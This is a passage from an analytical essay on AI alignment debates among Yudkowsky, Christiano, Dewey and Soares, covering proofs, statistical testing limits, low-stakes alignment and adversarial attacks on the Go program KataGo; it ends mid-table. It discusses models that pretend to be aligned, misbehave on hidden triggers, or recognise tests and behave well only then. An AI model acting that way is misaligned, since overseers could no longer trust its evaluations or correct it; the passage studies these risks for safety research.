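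Yudkowsky (2016) doubted that anyone could answer this question before the stage that matters. If simple learning systems behaved badly, Christiano might say that better prediction would fix the fault, but even if he was right, the fix might come too late. If small models behaved perfectly, Yudkowsky would object that they were tested on the same problems they were trained on. Christiano might reply that a superhuman system would generalise even better, but the test wouldn't have checked that. Yudkowsky also suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about policy, specifically about how dangerous it is to use a system that nobody understands on an abstract level. He did not object to pursuing both approaches at once.

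Yudkowsky doesn't dispute the historical record in his reply. His argument also applies to his own view, because if early tests can't show that learning will succeed, they can't show that it will fail either. Christiano later said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, that some observations would affect his opinion. One would be an AI system that behaves well to gain people's trust and then betrays them, despite modest efforts to prevent this. Another would be systems that exploit knowledge their overseers lack.

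### Dewey's estimate

Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded MIRI. In 2017 he put the chance that agent foundations research would prove very helpful at about 10 per cent, though he agreed with much of MIRI's case. He found theories such as AIXI unsatisfying, thought some design mistakes could be catastrophic, and expected that people would at some point be unable to intervene in certain advanced systems.

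Dewey mainly doubted that the theories would apply to real systems, and put the chance that they would at roughly 25 per cent. MIRI wanted axioms that completely describe good reasoning, but Dewey could find no case in which such axioms had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. One might describe a neural network that predicts its next input as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but this might not help anyone understand how the network works or fails. Any approximation fast enough to run might also lose the properties that made the axioms attractive.

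Dewey also expected a promising theory to attract more AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had collected opinions on five of MIRI's papers from seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers, and had formed the impression that the work would reduce the risks of AI less than other research could. Dewey saw a weakness in this evidence, because few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory either, and he believed that work was a significant advance in philosophy. Allowing for both doubts, he estimated about 20 per cent, assuming that other alignment research made little progress.

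He halved this figure because he expected other research to solve the problem. Developers could train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, so a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. The system could also consult people more in unfamiliar situations. Its understanding of human judgement would not need to be perfect, and Dewey quoted Christiano's remark that even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they don't approve of being killed. Christiano compared the right behaviour to a point surrounded by a huge crater of behaviour that is good enough. A system that lands anywhere in the crater will ask its users what to do and won't manipulate them, so it will improve.

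Later developments have weakened both parts of this estimate. Much of Dewey's 25 per cent came from the possibility that advanced AI would look unlike the machine learning of 2017. The leading systems are still neural networks trained on data, so that figure should probably be lower now. But developers have also moved away from his preferred alternative. His argument for its safety depended on the system taking steps a person would approve of. Developers do train language models on human writing and ratings, but since about 2024 they have also rewarded models for correct final answers in mathematics and programming, regardless of whether a person would approve of the steps.

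His 10 per cent was also high enough that he wanted some of the work to continue. Few other people were doing or funding it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size to find out whether he was wrong.

### Soares on theory and practice

Soares replied that he didn't expect advanced AI to be free of bugs or proved safe. A system with a serious flaw would most likely not work, or it might be so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to use it, though they might be unable to fix it in time. He was more concerned about early design decisions that look small. For example, in the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. Errors in finding where the text ends can cause a program to overwrite other data, and attackers still exploit them decades later.

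Soares also thought that Dewey had picked the wrong precedents. AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. The theories of Claude Shannon, Turing and Thomas Bayes were better examples of what he hoped for. Shannon proved in 1948 that every noisy communication channel has a maximum rate at which messages can get through almost without error. His proof did not give engineers a practical way to reach that rate, and they took more than forty years to come close, but all that time they could measure how far short of it they were.

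This is a good answer to Christiano's point about hand-coding. The historical record is about what programmers should build into a system, whereas Shannon's theory helped people understand systems they built in other ways. Christiano had himself observed that researchers increasingly use probability to analyse learned systems instead of building it into them. But Soares's examples don't show that a theory of ideal reasoning will help anyone analyse a neural network. Logical induction has so far had far less influence on engineering than Shannon's theory.

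Soares later accepted that learning had won and drew a gloomier conclusion from it than Sutton did. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he wrote that AI researchers once tried to develop a working theory of cognition and failed, and that most of their successors no longer try. He thought that the fastest way to build more powerful systems would probably continue to reveal little about how they work, and that the prospects for alignment were therefore poor unless somebody developed a science of artificial minds.

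One reader objected that this was like saying aerodynamics stopped being a science when people started building planes. A defender of Soares answered that the Wright brothers understood flight much better than anyone understands language models, and compared machine learning to ancient cooking and medicine, which had recipes that worked but few explanations. In Soares's view, each new success of machine learning widens the gap between what AI systems can do and what people know about them, so the parsers and translation programs it produced don't reassure him. His opponents have to argue that alignment doesn't require that knowledge, or that researchers can gain it by studying trained systems.

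### The comparison with Cyc

In an online discussion in 2026, a programmer who had worked around machine learning since the 1990s wrote that MIRI's papers of the 2010s had a "Cyc smell". The programmer thought Cyc, Chomsky's objections to statistics and MIRI's mathematics all rested on the same mistaken assumption, that people can make the inner workings of intelligence mostly readable. Anyone who puts a camera on a small robot soon learns that this is wrong. The robot has to turn the camera's array of numbers into a judgement such as "probably an apple, possibly a bunch of cherries", and the calculation always includes large tables of numbers that nobody can interpret. A spam filter that scores individual words is still fairly readable, but programs that recognise speech or objects are not.

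Another commenter made a similar complaint about a writer who wanted to base alignment on an understanding of how every part of the human brain works. The commenter compared TeX, a document program mathematicians use, with Microsoft Word. TeX is fairly compact because its users have to learn its rules, while Word needs vastly more code because it lets people put almost anything anywhere. A language model has to handle whatever people write, so the commenter concluded that no short, clean version of one exists.

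That is plausible for everything a model knows, but a safety property can be much simpler than the program it applies to. An operating system can stop Word from opening another user's files, and nobody needs to understand all of Word's code to verify this. A reader of Soares's 2023 post argued similarly, in favour of learning, that researchers may need far less understanding to be confident that a network will behave well in new situations than to rewrite it as a tidy program.

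Someone in the same discussion pointed out that the comparison with Cyc is also unfair to MIRI in one respect. Yudkowsky had criticised Cyc for years, and hoping for an elegant mathematical theory, even if mistaken, is a different mistake from Cyc's. Cyc's builders tried to write down millions of facts, whereas theories such as logical induction contain almost none. Cyc's failure is therefore good evidence that people can't write down everything a mind knows, but much weaker evidence about whether they can state what it means for an agent to accept correction.

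Another participant imagined a scholar in the last days of humanity, after learning has produced a superintelligent but unaligned machine. The scholar reflects that the rule-based AI of the 1980s never worked commercially but was probably compatible with provable safety. The story shows a gap in the argument from Cyc, since an approach can fall behind in capability for reasons unrelated to safety. It is not evidence that rule-based AI would have been safe.

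### "Artificial Addition"

Yudkowsky's own early writing supports both sides. In *Artificial Addition*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a world in which people can add but don't know how they do it. Their calculators use a table of facts typed in by experts, such as "Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen". The table covers numbers up to one hundred, so adding two hundred and two hundred produces an error. The calculators can only return what people have entered, and critics made roughly the same charge against hand-written knowledge bases like Cyc.

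But Yudkowsky also makes fun of the alternatives. Some people in the essay's world want a machine that learns the facts from sets of apples or reads them on the Web. Others want to train neural networks to add without anyone understanding how. Yudkowsky thought they were all avoiding the real problem, their own confusion about addition, and concluded that "clever strategies for bypassing your ignorance lead to shooting yourself in the foot".

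He took his historical example from the nonmonotonic logics that had run into trouble with the Yale shooting problem. If a burglar alarm rings, there has probably been a burglary, but a burglary becomes unlikely if there has just been a small earthquake. Researchers kept patching their logics to allow for such cases. The computer scientist Judea Pearl instead represented causes and effects as a network of probabilities. Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes each happen independently on one night in a thousand, that either always sets off the alarm, and that nothing else does. When the alarm rings, the chance of a burglary rises from 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent. News of an earthquake brings it back to 0.1 per cent without a special rule for earthquakes.

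Pearl's networks show that an insight can replace many patches, but language models show that builders can sometimes succeed without one. *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023) praises Yudkowsky's essay but says it has aged badly, because reading the Web turned out to work. It suggests that the comparison with addition misled him. Addition follows from a short rule, and he probably expected intelligence to follow from a similarly simple principle of probability. If intelligence is largely a collection of abilities such as language and induction, a system can acquire much of it from text. *The world where LLMs are possible* allows that a simple principle may still exist.

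This mistake is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's predictions about what learning can't do less, including those about alignment. But the essay also warns against building things one doesn't understand, and the success of language models doesn't refute that warning. It proves that people can create an ability without understanding it, but not that they can be sure of controlling the result.

### How alignment fares on the conditions

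Good average performance was enough in parsing and common-sense reasoning because examples were plentiful, people could recognise right answers, tests resembled real use, errors were tolerable, and researchers could try again after failures. Today's chat assistants meet most of these conditions reasonably well. The disagreement is mainly about agents more capable than the people who oversee them.

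People have written a lot about what they want and what they find unacceptable, and developers can pay raters for more examples. Whether models that learn this material also act on it is a separate dispute. But nobody has examples of a superhuman agent that could take control and chose not to. Developers can stage such situations for weaker models, but they have to assume that a superhuman one would behave the same way.

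The second requirement is that somebody can tell a good action from a bad one. People can easily reject a plan to paint the neighbours' cars. For harder cases, Christiano proposed that overseers thoroughly check a random sample of decisions, with help from other AI systems. If the system takes one second to make a decision and a check takes a day, checking one decision in 86,400 takes as much time as the system spends deciding. This is a good way to train for average quality, but the sample would miss a single disastrous decision more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

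A check is also useless if the overseers can't see what is wrong. AI Impacts records Christiano's distinction between two worries. In one, people know the right behaviour but can't tell whether a system is aiming at it or only appears to be. In the other, they have no test of what is right. Often no experiment or proof can settle a dispute about values, so more time and more reviewers may leave people further apart. Parsing didn't have this problem because researchers treated the annotators' tree as correct.

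Christiano and MIRI have argued longest about whether tests can resemble later use. MIRI's researchers often cite evolution, which selected people for having descendants and produced people who want many other things. Christiano replied that if people tried to breed a docile, friendly animal slightly more intelligent than themselves, they might well succeed. MIRI's researchers answered that the animal might not stay friendly after a radical change in its intelligence or circumstances. Christiano didn't see why it would need to, since each generation would only have to help people breed the next, slightly cleverer one. If he is right, no test has to cover a large change at once. MIRI's researchers seem to expect small departures to accumulate from one generation to the next, and nobody has found a way to settle this.

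Christiano accepts that one kind of input is hard to test even without any change in intelligence. A system might misbehave only on an input that it can easily recognise but testers can't easily produce. For example, the trigger might be a pair of large primes whose product is a particular 600-digit number. The system can check the pair with one multiplication, but testers who know only the product have no practical way to find the primes. Christiano hopes researchers can get around this by studying what a model would do on an input they can describe but can't construct, or by examining the model's internal workings. Both research programmes are unfinished.

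As for errors, even Soares expects most serious flaws to be visible or to stop a system from working. Christiano adds that a catastrophe would happen only if alignment were a real problem, developers failed to solve it, and people built the dangerous system anyway. Suppose four such things would have to go wrong, each with a 50 per cent chance. If they are independent, all four go wrong about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). If one underlying cause, such as general incompetence, makes them go wrong together, the figure can be as high as 50 per cent. Christiano acknowledges that the failures are correlated, but he thinks strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

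The two sides disagree most about whether developers will have the chance to try again. A reader of *Artificial Addition* called advanced AI "a William Tell target", because a near miss could be disastrous. Another reader replied that Tell must have practised on less dangerous targets before he shot the apple off his son's head. Developers are practising now by finding faults in current models and retraining them. Dewey expected that if a lack of basic theory was going to cause many problems, some would show up early enough to be informative. He made an exception for systems that behave well only until they are powerful enough to stop doing so. Practice helps with such a system only to the extent that it makes its mistakes before that point, and Yudkowsky worries that it won't.

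### From weak evidence to "easy"

Someone can accept everything that Christiano, Dewey and the critics of Cyc say about MIRI's methods and still think that alignment is very hard. Suppose that MIRI would have failed to formalise alignment with a probability of 95 per cent if alignment is hard for learned systems, and 80 per cent if it is easy. These figures are invented, but they represent the view that formal work usually fails either way. Bayes' rule then gives:

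P(hard | failure) = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.80(1 − p))

Here p is the probability that someone gave to "hard" before learning of the failure.

| Probability of "hard" before | Probability of "hard" after |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 80% | 83% |

The failure should barely change anyone's opinion. Someone who began at 80 per cent for other reasons, such as the difficulty of recognising bad behaviour in a more capable system, should stay close to 80.

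Christiano's opinions fit this pattern. He told AI Impacts that a few failed attempts at a problem are "not much" evidence that it is hard, since researchers often solve such problems after ten years of effort. Yet he guessed that the odds were two to one that alignment involved a real difficulty, and that failure to align AI would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10 per cent. He stressed that he had made these numbers up. His optimism came partly from experience with problems about algorithms, which he thought usually turn out to be either solvable within a century or provably impossible. He also gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve alignment on paper in advance.

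The programmer who compared MIRI with Cyc was more pessimistic still, and thought that MIRI overstated some particular dangers but was "far too optimistic" about alignment in general. On this view, the history of AI is bad news for alignment, because if intelligence is unreadable by nature, then learning is the only way to build it, and nobody may ever be able to check it properly.

Not all pessimists claim that alignment is unsolvable. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, wrote that he considered none of the difficulties he listed impossible for human science, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He expected that simple solutions exist but that people will find them too late. His example came from neural networks, most of which for decades used the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Its slope is never more than a quarter, so over ten layers it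 can shrink the training signal by a factor of about a million (4¹⁰). Researchers eventually replaced it with max(x, 0), which avoids this because its slope is 1 for positive numbers. This function is simpler than the sigmoid, but it took decades to become popular.

This example also suits Christiano's side, because researchers found the improvement by training networks and seeing what worked. A more recent defender of the pessimists says that alignment isn't hopeless, but that the optimists haven't begun to make a convincing case that they have ruled out all the ways a trained system can go wrong.

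## What a guarantee is, and what testing can show

A guarantee is a justified claim about how a system will behave in cases nobody has tested. People arguing about alignment use the word for four different demands, and some of their disagreement comes from having different ones in mind.

| Demand | How someone could meet it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Derive from the program's code that it meets a written specification | Whether the specification and the assumptions are right |
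| Very low failure probability | Observe a huge number of realistic trials | Whether later use resembles the trials |
| Correct behaviour on every input in a set, including the worst | Check each input, or prove something about all of them | What happens outside the set |
| Success with no chance to retry | Get it right the first time that failure would be final | Any fault that earlier attempts couldn't reveal |

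A system can meet one demand without meeting another. A program that adds two eight-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a tester can run them all and establish its worst case without a proof. A spam filter that lets through only one spam message in a billion still fails the worst-case demand. Space agencies have kept sending landers to Mars even though many earlier ones crashed and a failed landing can't be repaired.

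### What MIRI asked of proofs

In its writing, MIRI asked for less than a mathematical proof that an AI system is safe, although critics often assume it wanted one. In some texts, it still asked for more than its defenders admit.

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, explained the limits of proof in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). His main example was Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption system. Rabin proved that anyone who could break it could also find the prime factors of a large number. People called the system "provably secure", but nobody has proved that finding those factors is hard.

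The proof also left out something an attacker could do. In Rabin's system, the sender squares the message, divides by n and sends the remainder. The receiver knows the prime factors of n and can use them to find the square roots. The cryptographer Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could trick the receiver into decrypting a number of the attacker's choice. Suppose n is 77, although real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits. The attacker picks 10, squares it and sends the remainder, 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the receiver answers 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35. The largest common factor of 35 and 77 is 7, which is one of the secret primes. Rabin's theorem is still true, and it explains why the attack works: anyone who can get these square roots can factor n, and here the receiver supplies them.

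Proofs can also contain mistakes. In 2007 a group of cryptographers published a signature scheme with a proof of its security, and two years later another group broke it easily. The four-page proof had an error that nobody had noticed.

Muehlhauser expected all these gaps in any proof about an AI system. He thought the specification would be a much bigger problem than in cryptography, because stating what people want from an AI involves a lot of philosophy. He therefore expected proofs to increase confidence but not provide certainty. Yet the same text summarizes MIRI's message as "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." So in 2013, MIRI regarded proof as necessary but not sufficient. According to a note, MIRI didn't expect to verify a whole system, and developers might design only its top layer of control to suit proofs.

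Yudkowsky had used stronger language. In 2008 he wrote that he could see only one way to aim precisely enough, which was to build a mind whose self-modifications were "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic". He explained why he valued proofs in a 2005 comment, which MIRI later added to the notes. If the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because the steps don't fail independently. But if each step of a ten-thousand-step informal argument has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is about one in 22,000. Yudkowsky therefore wanted proofs about how a system rewrites itself, where small risks could add up over a billion modifications. Muehlhauser distinguished such proofs from proofs about what the system does in the physical world.

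MIRI later asked for less. In his 2017 reply to Dewey, Soares wrote that the code of an advanced AI doesn't need to be "literally proven-safe" to be worth running. In 2022 Yudkowsky said he was not talking about "provable" alignment or certainty. He would accept a system that carried out some very powerful task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought nearly all the difficulty was in making everyone's death less than nearly certain.

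This complicates the reply that alignment needs more reliability than parsing does. A parser that gets 96 per cent of phrases right has a higher success rate than Yudkowsky would require of an AI system, but his figure is for the whole outcome, and a system makes many decisions. If it makes a million, any of which could be fatal, and the risks are independent, an even chance of avoiding disaster requires a failure rate of about seven in ten million per decision. But if the main danger is that training gave the system the wrong goal, the decisions are good or bad together, so a failure rate per decision is the wrong measure.

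### The first critical try

What Yudkowsky demands is success without a retry. His argument that developers face this demand, which he calls the "first critical try", runs roughly as follows:

1. Above some level of capability, an unaligned system could kill everyone, so a failure at that level leaves nobody to try again.
2. Developers therefore can't train such a system by letting it fail dangerously and correcting it. They have to train it in conditions where failures are survivable.
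3. Its good behaviour then has to carry over to dangerous conditions, in which it has options it never had before, such as replacing the people who oversee it.
4. Some faults won't appear in the safe conditions. A weak system gains little from pretending to be aligned, but a strong one might gain a great deal.
5. Developers can't avoid the problem by building only weak systems, because somebody else will build a strong one.
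6. So their method has to work the first time that failure would be fatal.

For the fourth step, Yudkowsky offers a rough guess that about half of the problems will appear only after systems start pretending to be aligned. He assumes that this problem is typical in how early it appears and that he knows nothing else about the order, so the guess is hardly evidence. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the serious ones, reproduce them realistically, and find solutions that still work outside the laboratory.

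Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn about it from experiments and failures before then. He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the need to succeed on that try with an inability to learn beforehand. Researchers can already study small models of alignment failures. They also have standards for understanding networks, though they can't yet meet them.

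Christiano also rejects the large jump in the third step because, as in his breeding example, developers will keep training their systems as the systems gradually become more capable. He also doesn't expect systems to hide what they can do until it is too late, because training rewards impressive work and so would favor a system that showed its abilities over one that held back. He argues that before anyone has a system that could overpower humanity with new technology, they will have one that can do something slightly less impressive.

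This last argument is better against hidden abilities than against hidden goals, since a system with the wrong goal can also do impressive work. Christiano himself accepts that a very wide range of motives would lead a capable enough system to behave well in training, because behaving well helps it keep its influence. He replies that researchers can study this kind of pretence in advance, and that the problems that come after it matter to the outcome only if they solve it, in which case they will be able to see those problems and work on them.

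Like Dewey, one participant in an online exchange expected early failures to be informative, because the causes of the worst disasters would produce smaller ones first. Another saw no reason to think every serious fault would first appear in a survivable form. A system might pursue a target close to what people want and behave well until it is clever enough to exploit the difference. The optimist answered that before a trained system could work against its overseers, it would have to learn that doing so was worthwhile, and people could notice it learning this, but conceded that this argument couldn't justify more than 99 per cent confidence. The sceptic therefore wanted proofs, though only of supporting claims, such as a limit on certain kinds of error.

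People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but Christiano expects companies to be able to sell valuable AI products without having solved alignment. He therefore thinks that having to succeed on the first critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, though not so much harder for science. MIRI looked for a "coherent formula for corrigibility" and failed, but Christiano writes that this is "not much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable, since he doubts that MIRI could solve most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

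### How much a clean run of tests proves

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually report the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about three million such trials, or about 4.7 million in total if one fails. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a service used a billion times a year would fail about 1,000 times a year. That would be an excellent record for a parser, but not for a system that could do irreparable harm in a single failure.

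Three million trials are feasible for a language model, because developers can run many copies at once. If each trial takes ten seconds, a thousand copies finish in a little over eight hours. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take the same thousand copies almost a year.

Somebody also has to judge whether each trial succeeded. If the judge overlooks half of all failures at random, testers need twice as many clean trials for the same bound. If the judge always overlooks one kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal it.

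### What engineers learned from very reliable software

Engineers who write software for aircraft and reactors have dealt with these numbers for decades. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), this still leaves about one chance in ten of at least one such failure among a thousand aircraft over thirty years. The requirement isn't excessive, since an aircraft has many critical systems, but as they quote it, it doesn't cover software faults.

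In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take to test software to a similar standard. They considered a program allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which gives an average time to failure of ten billion hours. Testers running one copy until it failed should expect to wait more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. The calculation assumes that the chance of failure per input stays the same over time. If it doesn't, testing takes even longer.

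Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system gets only one input a month, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing takes just 16 days. Butler and Finelli thought this was of little use for aircraft, whose control systems take in about ten inputs a second. An AI system might fit the exception better if it rarely has an opportunity to do serious harm, but only if testers can stage such opportunities realistically.

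Finding and fixing faults is also a slow way to reach very high reliability, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a military command system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. In some large systems that another researcher studied, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious engineer would want another long run without failures after each one. This risk is greater for neural networks, because retraining can change many parameters at once, including those behind behaviour that had already passed its tests.

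How much confidence does past success justify? If an observer starts with no knowledge of the system, and it has run for t₀ hours without failing, Littlewood and Strigini calculate

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10 per cent. Similar reasoning applies to methods of development. If a method has succeeded on all n of the projects that used it, the chance that it will succeed on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a company's last ten models all turned out to be aligned, this formula gives a probability of 11/12, or 92 per cent, that the next will be too, provided that it resembles the earlier ones. An 8 per cent chance of failure may be tolerable if people can correct the model, but it would be alarming on a first critical try.

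Engineers can start from stronger beliefs if they have good reasons for them. In other branches of engineering, those reasons include simple designs and small changes from one trusted product to the next. Christiano's picture of gradual training resembles this practice. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. The same is true of AI models. Without such a measure, it is hard to tell whether a change is small enough for past success to count as evidence about the new version.

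Some complex software has been extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime per year until a large outage in January 1990. But it is hard to know in advance which systems will be this reliable. A system, including an AI system, may be safe even if its makers can't demonstrate that it is.

Regulators have had to work with this gap. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that requirements had become even stricter. A new British reactor needed a protection system that fails at most once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred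 times stricter than that for the earlier Sizewell B reactor. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was then whether the test equipment and the method of judging the results could be trusted.

They also rejected a common reading of their earlier work, that no one can ever support a claim beyond some fixed number. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

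### Tests that differ from use

The 3/n rule applies only if the trials are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs the system gets in use. Suppose one use in a thousand involves a situation the tests never include, and the system fails half the time in that situation. Its failure rate in use is then one in two thousand, which is 500 times the bound that three million clean trials seemed to establish. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would leave out the same situation.

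Trials also aren't independent if they resemble one another. Testers might generate three million prompts from 300 templates by changing the names and numbers. If the system's behaviour depends almost entirely on the template, the testers learn little more than they would from 300 trials, which support a bound of 1 per cent.

Testing is harder when the system can detect the test. Even simple software can do this. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the emissions controls fully only then. The cars passed repeatedly, but their results were poor evidence of how much they polluted on the road. Engineers had written this behaviour into the software, whereas a trained model might learn it without anyone intending it, because its training may reward good behaviour in situations that look like tests.

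Suppose a model misbehaves only when it is confident that the situation is real. A clean test is then evidence about real use only if the model mistakes the test for real use. If one test in a hundred is that convincing, three million clean tests provide only as much evidence as 30,000 would, and the upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand. If no test is that convincing, the tests put no bound on how often the model misbehaves in real use.

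Bayes' rule gives the same result. A safe model would pass every test, and so would an unsafe model that always recognises tests. Someone who considered the unsafe model one-ninth as likely as the safe one before testing should still think so after three million passes. Changing that estimate requires other evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings, or tests that the model can't distinguish from use. Researchers had no reason to worry about this with ordinary parsers, which made large errors on new kinds of text but didn't do better because they were being tested.

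### Low stakes and high stakes

In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano describes a version of the alignment problem in which good average performance is enough. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This requires, among other things, that AI systems can't quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training.

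Developers can then train the system on the decisions that come up in practice. When conditions change (distribution shift), the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before much damage accumulates.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let T be the number of decisions, ρ the most that a single decision can change the expected value of the future, and k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within a constant multiple of

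ρ × k × √T

Suppose one decision can cost at most a dollar, retraining lags by 100 decisions, and the constant is 1. Over a million decisions, the loss is at most 100,000 dollars, or ten cents per decision. Over a hundred million decisions, it is at most a million dollars, or one cent per decision, so the bound on the average loss shrinks as the system keeps running. But if a single decision could destroy everything people value, ρ would be as large as the total value at stake, and the bound would be useless.

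Mathematicians can prove bounds like this for simple learning problems, where the error has a single valley that training can descend into. The error of a neural network doesn't have that shape. Christiano expects similar bounds to hold for neural networks anyway, but he has no proof. His argument also assumes that someone can measure how good each decision was. He doesn't regard low-stakes alignment as safe without such a measure, because if people can't understand what AI systems are doing, the situation can get worse through many small steps, none of which looks important.

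He calls the other part of the problem "handling catastrophes", and says he doesn't quite know how to formulate it. So even a leading proponent of learning has no exact statement of the part in which single decisions matter. In his own research, he also aims for more than Yudkowsky's fifty per cent. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* describes that research as focused on cases where almost every factor turns out badly, although he expects easier cases to add a lot to humanity's chances of survival.

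Parsing was a low-stakes problem, and annotators' trees showed which parses were right, so its history is a reason for optimism about low-stakes alignment wherever people can recognise a bad decision. One reader of Christiano's post later declared the low-stakes problem solved in practice, but cited no specific results. The history of parsing provides no comparable evidence about high-stakes alignment, because no parser could make an error that people couldn't undo.

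Developers can partly control which kind of problem they face. A company lowers ρ if it requires a person's approval for any payment over 100 dollars that an AI system makes, and it lowers k if it reviews the payments every hour instead of every month. Both measures move the system closer to the conditions in which learning has worked well. They work only as long as the system can't get around them, and for a very capable system, saying that it can't is itself a claim about the worst case.

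## How trained systems behave under deliberate search and in new conditions

In Christiano's low-stakes case, individual mistakes are acceptable as long as the average is good. Where a single mistake matters, it would help if systems that do very well on average also did well on their worst inputs. The board game Go is a fair test of whether they do, because the best programs have been far stronger than any person for years. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it.

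### An opponent trained to beat one program

KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, learned by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move, and users can set the number of visits, which is roughly how many positions it examines. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo plays much better than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo:

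1. The adversary starts with random parameters and plays against an early version of KataGo, which no longer learns.
2. When the adversary looks ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires running the network on chosen positions, but not seeing its parameters.
3. The adversary learns only from its own moves, so it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.
4. Once it wins often enough, the researchers switch to a later version of KataGo, and eventually let KataGo search further before each move.

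The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang's group added a rule against such passes, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the procedure against the repaired program and got an adversary that instead induces KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often lowers this estimate only one move before the capture.

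This second adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

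Amateurs and professionals had been playing against KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang's group knew, nobody had exploited either weakness. Those opponents were trying to win, but they played normal Go, so even three years of their games didn't show how KataGo would do against an opponent chosen specifically to beat it.

### Attempts to train the weakness away

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits. Wang's group then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

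Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was the developers' own method, after it had run for longer. For the second, the researchers spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the new KataGo. For the third, they trained a Go program that used a transformer, the design behind language models, because KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might make a large ring hard to follow.

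The table gives the results of adversaries trained to beat each program. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

| Program | Defence | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Some training from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
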